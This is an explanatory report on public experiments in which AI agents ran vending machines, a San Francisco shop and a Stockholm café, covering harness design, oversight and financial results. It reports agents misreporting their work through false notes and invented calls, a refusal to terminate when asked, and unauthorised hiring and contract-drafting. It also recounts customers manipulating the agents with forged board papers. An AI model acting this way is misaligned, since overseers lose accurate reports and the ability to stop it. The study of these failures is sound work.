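# AI-run businesses and AI-managed investment portfolios: what public experiments show about oversight and accountability

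## What is an AI-run business or an AI-managed portfolio?

An AI-run business is a shop, café or online company in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes most of the everyday decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and sometimes whom to hire. An AI-managed portfolio is an investment account in which such a model picks what to buy and sell. Since 2025 several companies have tried both in public, often with real money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop for about a month. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a model. The start-up Nof1 ran a set of trading contests called Alpha Arena. Business Standard reported that eight models each got $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares. All three companies have a stake in the results.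 Anthropic sells Claude, Andon Labs builds its reputation on finding out how such systems fail, and Nof1 sells software for building trading agents.

### How the loop works

The programs in charge are agents. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives almost the same definition. A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request in the right format, the harness sends an email or places an order, then returns the outcome to the model as text. The harness also holds the instructions, the memory, the data feeds and the limits. The operator is the person or company that sets the agent up, gives it money and can stop it.

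*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a simulation in which one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan.

1. **Instruction.** A standing text tells the agent to maximise net assets (cash plus unexpired stock at cost) and lists the costs and rules. It prescribes no strategy.
2. **Observation.** Each morning the agent receives a report on cash, recent profit and loss, stock in the warehouse and in transit, coming holidays and the state of each machine.
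3. **Decision.** The model works out what to do next, for instance that the campus machines need more drinks.
4. **Tool call.** It picks one of 18 tools. Some look up sales or order stock. Others send a worker to refill a machine, at 35 yuan per machine per day.
5. **Result.** The simulator accepts or rejects the action and returns a message. In one run it rejected all 49 allocations in a restocking batch, because the agent had looked at total warehouse stock and not at whether the particular products were there.
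6. **Memory.** The agent can write to a notebook that persists. It then ends the day, the simulator works out the sales, and a new morning begins.

The agent repeats the loop of observation, decision, tool call and result within the day. The agents averaged between about 3 and 22 tool calls per simulated day, depending on the model. An agent managing an investment account follows the same loop. It observes prices, holdings and news, decides what to do, uses a tool to send an order to a broker, and receives confirmation of the trade and its price.

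A system can use a language model without being an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. A program that reorders milk whenever fewer than ten cartons remain is a workflow, even if a model writes the email to the dairy. An agent chooses its own next step, which makes it useful for open-ended jobs but also lets errors compound.

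Results always depend on the harness as well as the model. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Business Standard that a language model needs a very sophisticated harness and data platform to have even a chance of making money. Harnesses also become outdated. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, developers build in assumptions about what a model cannot do, and those assumptions stop being true as models improve.

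### Why memory matters over weeks

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it the relevant history every time. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how much the harness can send. A shop soon produces more history than fits, so Anthropic gave its shopkeeper note-taking tools.

Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows, which limits the benefit of a larger window. The model relates every token (a word or a piece of one) to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Developers therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises the history and starts afresh from the summary, or have the agent keep notes outside the window. Both methods can lose details that matter weeks later.

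*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the founders of Andon Labs, reports the best-known early failures. In its tests, agents ran a single simulated vending machine. At each step the agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. A typical collapse began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of their delivery date, though they were due later that day, and its attempt to restock failed. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again that evening. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead announced that the business was closing, then emailed the FBI about the $2 daily fee that the simulation kept charging.

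There is little evidence that the small context window caused the failures. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and one small model did worse when given larger windows. These were early-2025 models with five runs each, so the numbers are rough. Still, they suggest that an early mistaken belief, which then affects every later decision, is at least as big a problem as lost history.

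Agents can also fail to use their notes or record false information in them. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved them. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a Fortune conference and recorded items as procured when it had not procured them. Newer models still have problems like these. In one run by Shi and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash asked on day 163 for four units of a product at each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units in total. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests.

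### Five questions behind "fully AI-run"

The phrase "fully AI-run" doesn't distinguish between who sets the goal, who decides, who carries out the decision, who can stop it, and who is liable, though these can be different parties. Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, Quill Ltd rents a stationery shop and puts an AI agent in charge of it. In the second, Marta, a nurse, connects an AI agent to a brokerage account holding $20,000.

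| | Quill's shop | Marta's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Quill's two founders: turn a profit within a year | Marta: beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, without borrowing |
| Who decides? | The agent, on stock and prices; the founders, on dismissals and any purchase above $500 | The agent, on which shares to trade and when |
| Who carries it out? | Two shop assistants; the harness, for emails and card payments | The broker's computers |
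| Who can stop it? | The founders, by freezing the card | Marta, by withdrawing the agent's access; the broker, by rejecting orders |
| Who is liable? | Quill, which signed the lease and the employment contracts | Marta bears the losses; any claim on the broker or the software's maker depends on contract and law |

Deciding is the hardest of the five to pin down, because an agent can make nearly all of the decisions while people stay involved in the few that matter most. Lichtenberg reported that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told an editor at Fortune that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Yet according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna, the agent at Andon Market, recommended dismissing a worker only after Andon Labs had told it to look up its own attendance policy, and people then reviewed the recommendation and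 carried it out. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own name, describes dozens of daily decisions on orders, prices and schedules, most of them made without human input, and a "Board" that Luna consults when it gets stuck. This is the agent's own account, not independent evidence, but it is compatible with the dismissal story.

A Fortune employee asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal is less worrying than it sounds, because a shop could not stay in business if its agent quit whenever a customer asked. But a stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, by cutting off its bank card, login or server access.

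A job title is weak evidence of whether an AI runs a business. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market and that the store's success or failure was "on me". But The Next Web reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff.

Companies gave programs such titles before today's agents existed. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL would have a vote on its board, and in 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2017 a US exchange-traded fund began choosing shares with the help of IBM's Watson system. In each case people and companies remained legally responsible.

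### Three arrangements for a portfolio

"AI-managed" covers at least three arrangements in finance, and a good result under one says little about the others.

Sometimes **the AI suggests and a person trades**. The model reads filings and news and proposes purchases, but a person must place each order. The returns therefore depend on both the model's picks and which of them the person follows. This is close to normal practice in large firms. Business Standard found that quantitative funds use language models to parse news and hedge funds use them to draft memos, with "human in the loop" still the motto for trading real money.

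In Marta's case, **the AI trades within limits**. The operator or broker sets the maximum position size, which shares the agent may trade and whether it may borrow, and the agent places orders on its own within those limits. The limits cap the damage from any single order, but they don't stop the agent from making a thousand poor trades that are each small enough to be allowed.

**Conventional machine-learning funds** are much older than chatbots. Researchers train a statistical model on prices and company data, the model outputs forecasts, and ordinary trading software turns the forecasts into orders. Human managers choose the data, set the risk limits and retire the model when it stops working. These funds don't use a language model to read instructions and decide what to do next. A fund company that advertises "AI" may well mean this kind of fund.

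### Oversight and accountability

People can oversee an agent at three points. With **approval beforehand**, or "human in the loop", an action takes effect only after a person approves it. With **monitoring**, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but someone watches its actions as they happen or shortly afterwards and can step in. With **review afterwards**, someone examines the record after the actions have taken effect and can change the instructions, repair what can be repaired or end the experiment.

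Whether people should approve an AI's actions beforehand or review them afterward depends on how many actions there are and how hard they are to undo. Quill's founders can fix a badly priced notebook next week, so review is enough, but dismissing an employee is harder to reverse and calls for approval. Approval becomes impractical when there are many actions. In one two-week Alpha Arena contest, Alibaba's Qwen model placed 1,418 trades, about 140 per trading day. Fixed limits, such as a spending cap or the maximum number of steps Anthropic suggests, can partly make up for this because they work when nobody is watching, though they only prevent problems that the person who set them anticipated.

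Oversight is an activity, while accountability is the obligation of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. If Quill's founders ignored the shop for six months, they would still owe the rent. If they paid a contractor to watch the agent overnight, the contractor would oversee it but would not be accountable to Quill's landlord or customers.

Explaining a decision requires a trustworthy record, and the agent's own notes may not be one. During Project Vend, the shopkeeper's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that Anthropic says never took place. A log that the harness keeps automatically is more reliable, but it shows only what the agent did, not why.

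### What each kind of evidence can show

Most readers want to know whether an agent can make money in the real world. The kinds of evidence on this question rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

A **simulation** puts the agent in an artificial world, where the same test can be repeated to show how much results vary, while a real shop gives only one result. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into $2,218 on average over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476 without a single sale. Simulations also allow fair comparisons. Shi and colleagues found that all 15 of their runs ended with more than the starting capital, but four of the five models did worse on average than a simple rule-based stock-control program. The weakness is that the customers are artificial. Shi and colleagues calibrated demand to sales records from 99 real machines but set the price sensitivity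 themselves, without checking it against data.

A **backtest** runs a trading strategy on past market data. Backtesting a language model is almost worthless if the test period falls within its training data. In Business Standard's example, a model tested in 2026 on trading in March 2020 has already learned how prices moved that month. This error is called look-ahead bias. Testing only on dates after the training data ends avoids it, but makes the test much shorter.

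**Paper trading** uses live prices and imaginary money. It removes look-ahead bias because future prices are unknown when each trade is chosen. It does not test execution, because the tester has to assume what price each order would have got, and imaginary orders never move the market.

Trials with **live money** add real costs and counterparties, including customers who try to talk an AI shopkeeper into discounts. Most public trials use live money, and most are short. Jim Moran, who tracks trading contests on his blog Flat Circle, told Business Standard that most of the contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Organisers also decide what to publish and when to stop a trial.

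An **audited fund record** shows returns after fees over years, and an outside accountant has checked that the assets exist and the accounts are fairly stated. It is the best evidence that a return happened, but an audit does not establish whether the return came from skill or how many of the decisions the AI made.

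## How did an AI shopkeeper do in an office and a newsroom?

Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend to test whether a model that could run a simulated vending machine could also run a real one. It failed at first, and the shop lost money in the spring of 2025, but by October the shop was making a profit every week. Late that year, Wall Street Journal reporters got a version of the shop for their newsroom and talked the AI into giving away its stock.

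The two companies that ran the office trials also supplied most of what is known about them. Anthropic's reports contain charts of the shop's finances but no ledger that an outsider could check.

### Five weeks with a fridge

The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also posed as the wholesalers. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article about Anthropic, calls this a precaution that turned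 out to be justified.

Sherry reports in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* that the trial ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and that the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770.

Much of that loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and then colleagues wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports that the shop's net worth fell by 17% on a single day in April as a result. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000 that morning, that day's drop accounts for most of the five-week loss.

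Customers also talked the agent into discounts. Employees got discount codes by asking for them on Slack, and others then used the codes to lower prices Claudius had already quoted. Some employees invented codes, and one got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, describes a colleague who got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. Claudius also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

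Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them noted that employees made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

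Claudius did some of the work well. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It also refused requests for dangerous goods and for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave the discounts because Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant users' requests. That explanation fits the record, but the company didn't test it by running the shop with a differently trained model.

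### The claim to be human

On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking. When a real employee pointed out that no Sarah worked there, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have telephoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office. Claudius then said it had visited in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the TV show The Simpsons.

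The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. The episode ended after the agent noticed the date and concluded that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The episode lasted 36 hours, according to *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders.

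Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. The company acknowledges that parts of the set-up were misleading, since Claudius was talking to people over Slack while its instructions described email. No money seems to have gone missing. But the agent came close to breaking with its only supplier over an employee who didn't exist, though it had no real email account to carry out the threat.

### What Anthropic changed

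On 18 December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced Sonnet 3.7. The shop now had four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic had rebuilt much of the harness, but it had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation.

Several of the new tools addressed failures from the spring. The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident. Payment links let it collect money before ordering special items. It also got a database of customers and orders, a reminder tool and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would see every purchase first.

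Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before quoting either. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic describes the new procedure as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters, and counts it among the most effective changes it made.

A separate agent called Clothius took over T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks this division of labour helped.

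The shop's finances improved a great deal. Anthropic's chart of weekly results from March to December 2025, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, shows heavy losses in April and May, then smaller swings, then a profit every week from October. Branded stress balls, the bestseller, earned a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%. Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why the hats were so cheap.

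It is harder to say how much money this came to. In one message, the shop's AI manager reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, so the business was small. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct difference is $12,350.80, so its figures need some caution. Anthropic doesn't state whether the profits allow for the cost of running the models or for the time its own staff spent helping. Some tungsten cubes became profitable only after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, and Anthropic doesn't say who bore that cost either.

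### The AI manager

Anthropic made another agent, which it named Seymour Cash, the chief executive to manage Claudius. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel reserved for the agents. Seymour also required its approval for all financial decisions. Anthropic hoped this would stop the discounts and free items.

After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than a discount. On a hypothetical $15 item that cost the shop $10, a 20% discount still leaves a $2 profit, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $10 loss. Anthropic published how much the frequency of each changed but not the sums involved, so readers can't tell from its report whether the manager saved money overall.

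Seymour also approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, and turned down more than a hundred. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite having Seymour as its chief executive.

So Anthropic credits the procedures and tools, and gives the manager little or no credit. That judgement is plausible, but Anthropic did not measure the effect of each change separately. It introduced new models, tools, rules and sites over the same months, and kept no shop running without them for comparison. It also mentions that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the software had stayed the same. The Decoder concluded that structure mattered more for profit than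 raw intelligence, but the evidence does not establish this, because the models improved too.

### Why a copy makes a weak supervisor

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. That makes a manager less useful as a check. Suppose the shopkeeper accepts one bad request in ten. If the manager also accepts one in ten, but its mistakes are unrelated to the shopkeeper's, only one bad request in a hundred gets past both. If the manager falls for exactly the same arguments as the shopkeeper, one in ten still gets through. Seymour's hundred-odd refusals suggest that the real pair was somewhere between these extremes.

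Two things make a bad result more likely with such a pair. They have had the same training, so a tendency to please the customer affects both. They may also be working from the same information. If the manager gets its information about a customer from the shopkeeper, it gets the version of the customer's case that the shopkeeper has already accepted.

A required look-up avoids both problems. Claudius has to get the cost of a tungsten cube from a supplier or the inventory system, so customers can't argue the number down. This is probably why the rule helped the shop more than a chief executive did.

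### Onions and a security guard

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither agent objected, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The deal was a bet on the price, because the engineer would buy the onions elsewhere. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, for instance, the shop would have owed the engineer $60.

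Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that Anthropic interprets as banning such contracts. Seymour cancelled the deal and apologised.

The other near-miss began when an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer, at $10 an hour. A different employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Claudius replied that the hire would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway, which was a weak safeguard given how Seymour had handled the onions.

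In both cases, a colleague who knew the relevant law, or at least knew it existed, caught the mistake on Slack. The AI manager caught neither mistake, and had drafted the onion contract itself. Claudius's customers were unusual in pointing out such problems, since a member of the public who has negotiated a favourable contract with a shop has little reason to mention that it's illegal.

Anthropic's overseers had to intervene in the choice of a chief executive. While staff were voting on a name for the new executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius announced that Mihir, a human, was now chief executive. The overseers took back control and gave the post to Seymour.

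### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper. The company wanted harsher testers in a place it didn't control, so it put a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let reporters try the set-ups from both phases. Wilkins retells the newspaper's account of what happened in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

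The agent began with $1,000. At first a person approved each order, but later the agent could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. The Journal then opened the Slack channel to about 70 staff.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything in the machine was free. Another journalist convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero. Others got it to order bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation it had said it wouldn't buy. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed, and Wilkins doesn't explain which.

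Seymour Cash eventually ended the free promotion. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit vending. Seymour resisted for a while, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. This happened in the newer, second-phase set-up, to which Anthropic had added Seymour as a supervisor to stop giveaways.

The forgery worked for much the same reason as the vote for Big Mihir. In both cases a customer made a claim about who was in charge, and the agents treated it as information about the business. A model that is harder to persuade would help, and so would a rule that the agents accept instructions from the board only through a channel customers can't write to.

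The trial ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt, according to Wilkins. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says it lost over $1,000 and finished more than $1,000 in debt. These figures don't quite agree, because a business that starts with $1,000 and ends $1,000 in debt has lost $2,000. The true loss may be anywhere between $1,000 and $2,000. Graham called the result "enormous progress" and said he expected a model like Claudius to make people a lot of money one day.

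Reporters who send a vending machine 140 messages aren't typical shoppers, so the loss is a poor guide to what an ordinary week in an ordinary office would cost. The experiment is more useful as a test of security, because a shop open to everyone has to withstand its most determined customer. Long needed only patience and some fake paperwork to exploit this shop.

### Did better models and tools solve the problem?

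The later shop seems to have solved much of the problem of serving honest customers. It found goods, priced them above cost and delivered them, week after week. But its customers were insiders, which may have made the job easier in some ways and harder in others than serving the public.

Anthropic's employees teased the agent more than the public would, which makes the autumn profits more impressive. But Lewis-Kraus notes that Anthropic bans almost all branded merchandise for security reasons, so its staff could hardly get an Anthropic stress ball anywhere else. The stress ball may have become the shop's bestseller as much because of that scarcity as because of the agent's commercial judgement. Anthropic's reports also don't mention rent, which would be a large expense for most shops.

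The sites were few and similar. Besides Anthropic's machines, Andon Labs has some in the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so these customers also worked for AI companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the network was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. People might not be able to monitor a chain of a thousand machines this closely, and Anthropic itself wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

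Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, Andon Labs' purchasing agent. One used Claude to forge a letter of official approval for a request, with hotel stationery and the names of senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo did better than Seymour did with the board papers, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Lichtenberg lists refusals of things like firearms and marijuana, and Claudius was already refusing dangerous goods in its first month, while it was giving away tungsten. It remains unknown whether Vendo would have held out against 140 friendly messages about a discount.

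Lukas Petersson, Backlund's co-founder, told the Fortune audience that the vending machine at Anthropic now runs so well that he doubts humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Lichtenberg reports no comparison with a human shopkeeper. Vendo also failed without being tricked. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, then bought everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent handles a single task well but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once.

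## What happened when an AI managed a shop and a café with human staff?

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. Unlike the office shops, both had human staff. The agents got the businesses open and found people to work in them, but then excused nearly everything the workers did, ordered some very strange stock and lost track of their own decisions. The shop hadn't made a profit by September. Its agent recommended firing a worker that summer, which Andon Labs believes was a first for an AI, but only after Andon Labs employees had prompted it twice.

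### The shop on Union Street

Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on 2102 Union Street, in San Francisco's upscale Cow Hollow district, for a shop called Andon Market. The shop belongs to a company that Andon Labs fully owns, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card, internet access, email, a phone line and security cameras, and told it to open a shop and turn a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, and SFist (2026) reported that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative at all.

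Luna has run on at least three versions of Anthropic's Claude. It used Sonnet 4.6 when it set up the shop, which opened on 1 April, and Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. By the time of a later incident in July, it was using Fable 5. The shop's results therefore can't be attributed to any one model.

Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, registered the shop for rubbish collection and had a security system installed. It chose to sell candles, art prints, the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions that one of the books was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail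 experience. The people it hired do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

Some of Luna's mistakes were funny and cost little. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because it couldn't use a location menu. It drew the shop's logo, a moon with a face, slightly differently every time. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask whether somebody could come in.

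Buying anything could also be very hard. In June two psychiatry researchers from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs. Customers place orders with Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The Next Web reports that the pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sometimes didn't answer and sent payment links that failed. The mugs arrived broken. A human shop assistant with a till would have finished the sale in a minute, so in this case the AI made the shop worse at selling things.

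### The café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April on Norrbackagatan. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, manages it, and baristas make the coffee. Andon Labs again supplied a lease, some starting money and an instruction to make a profit. The company told Euronews (2026) that Mona secured the permits, designed the menu, found the suppliers, and interviewed and hired the staff.

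Mona's ordering was worse than Luna's. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas told it they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

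Mona's mistakes have the same cause as many of Claudius's. Each purchase sounded reasonable when described in text (cafés use eggs, and canned tomatoes keep) but overlooked a physical fact that anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed. An agent that knows its café only through messages and reports depends on the staff to tell it such facts, and here the baristas did so only after the eggs had arrived.

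A visitor whose account appears in Business Today (2026) liked the café's avocado toast but walked past the entrance twice because the sign was so small. A screen on the wall showed the café's profit in real time, and customers could call the manager on a telephone.

### How much money did they lose?

Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, citing a report in Time magazine, states that the shop's bank balance fell by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

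Even the correct figure may not be the shop's true loss, because Mint doesn't mention whether the rent and wages came out of this account. Rent for five months is $37,500, nearly as much as the $38,814 fall in the balance. Andon Market's website lists opening hours that add up to 56 a week. If one person is always on duty at an assumed $20 an hour, wages for the first 18 weeks come to about $20,000. If the account paid both, the shop's sales must have covered about $19,000 of them, plus all of its stock and fittings. That is possible for a shop with so much press coverage, but it's also possible that Andon Labs pays some of these bills separately, in which case the shop lost more than $38,814.

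Rent explains the fall much better than Luna's lenient management, which Time partly blamed, according to Mint. At an assumed gross margin of 50%, Andon Market has to sell about $500 of goods every day just to pay its rent, and a human manager would have had the same problem. Lenient management can't explain much of the fall, because a few lost mornings in a gift shop don't cost thousands of dollars, and Luna said one late opening fell in an hour that was always quiet.

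The café started with less money. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* gives its original budget as more than $21,000, much of it spent on setting up. By May it had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Because set-up is a one-off cost, these figures are weak evidence of whether the café could cover its costs in an ordinary month. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, reports 50 to 80 customers a day.

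Both businesses seem to have kept going. The Swedish business site Dagens PS still described Mona as the café's boss in *Kom för sent till jobbet*, its article on the summer's dismissal. On 15 September News Anyway reported that Andon Market was making sales but no profit. If the shop's bank balance keeps falling at the same rate, the money will last until about April 2027. The lease runs for roughly two years after that, and its full cost of $270,000 was always far more than Luna's budget, so Andon Labs has to support the shop financially whatever Luna does.

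### Who the staff work for

Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," then added, "For now." It predicted in the same post that people won't be able to stay in the loop, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Andon Labs staff watch the shop through an alert system and can step in over Slack. Dagens PS reports that they also help with complicated matters such as permits.

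The guarantee protects workers from Luna's mistakes, and the experiment would be hard to defend without it. It also makes Luna's job easier than an ordinary employer's. A small shop that is losing money may have to cut hours or pay people late, and how a manager handles that is one of the more important things to know about them. Luna's staff get paid however badly the shop does, so Andon Market can't show how an AI would treat people whose wages depended on its results.

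The workers disagree about what the job is like. One of the first people Luna hired told Moneywise that he had been impressed and "a little jarred" to be hired by an AI. A part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026), whose reporter visited in August, that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". His main worry was that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. But an employee told Time, according to Mint, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." The employee also called Luna lenient, so his objection was to having an AI as a boss at all.

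### Bosses that always say yes

Andon Labs examined how the two agents, Luna and Mona, managed people over about four months. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's article on the research, the agents approved all 26 staff requests for time off and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals.

A manager that approves every request can harm its staff. Luna approved a schedule of seven working days in a row, which can entitle a worker in California to extra pay. Andon Labs would have been responsible for any breach. In Stockholm, according to Nova News, Mona hired one barista after a 30-minute interview, messaged him at night and forgot his holiday requests, and he bought things for the café with his own money. Approving a holiday doesn't help a worker if the manager then forgets about it. If Mona never answered some of the requests, the count of 26 approvals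 overstates how generous the agents were.

Luna responded strictly to staff behaviour it could observe at the time. Claw Times, relaying an NBC News report, says Luna noticed an employee using a phone during a slow hour in still images from a security camera, and tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said this felt "dystopian". Another time, an employee who was alone in the shop sent a message about leaving briefly, and Luna told them to turn round and come straight back.

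Luna was lenient about lateness but reacted sharply to an empty shop or a phone in somebody's hand, which a single image or message can reveal. Each late arrival looks trivial on its own, and a manager has to remember the earlier ones to see that they matter. This fits Petersson's view that current agents follow direct instructions well but rarely act on their own initiative.

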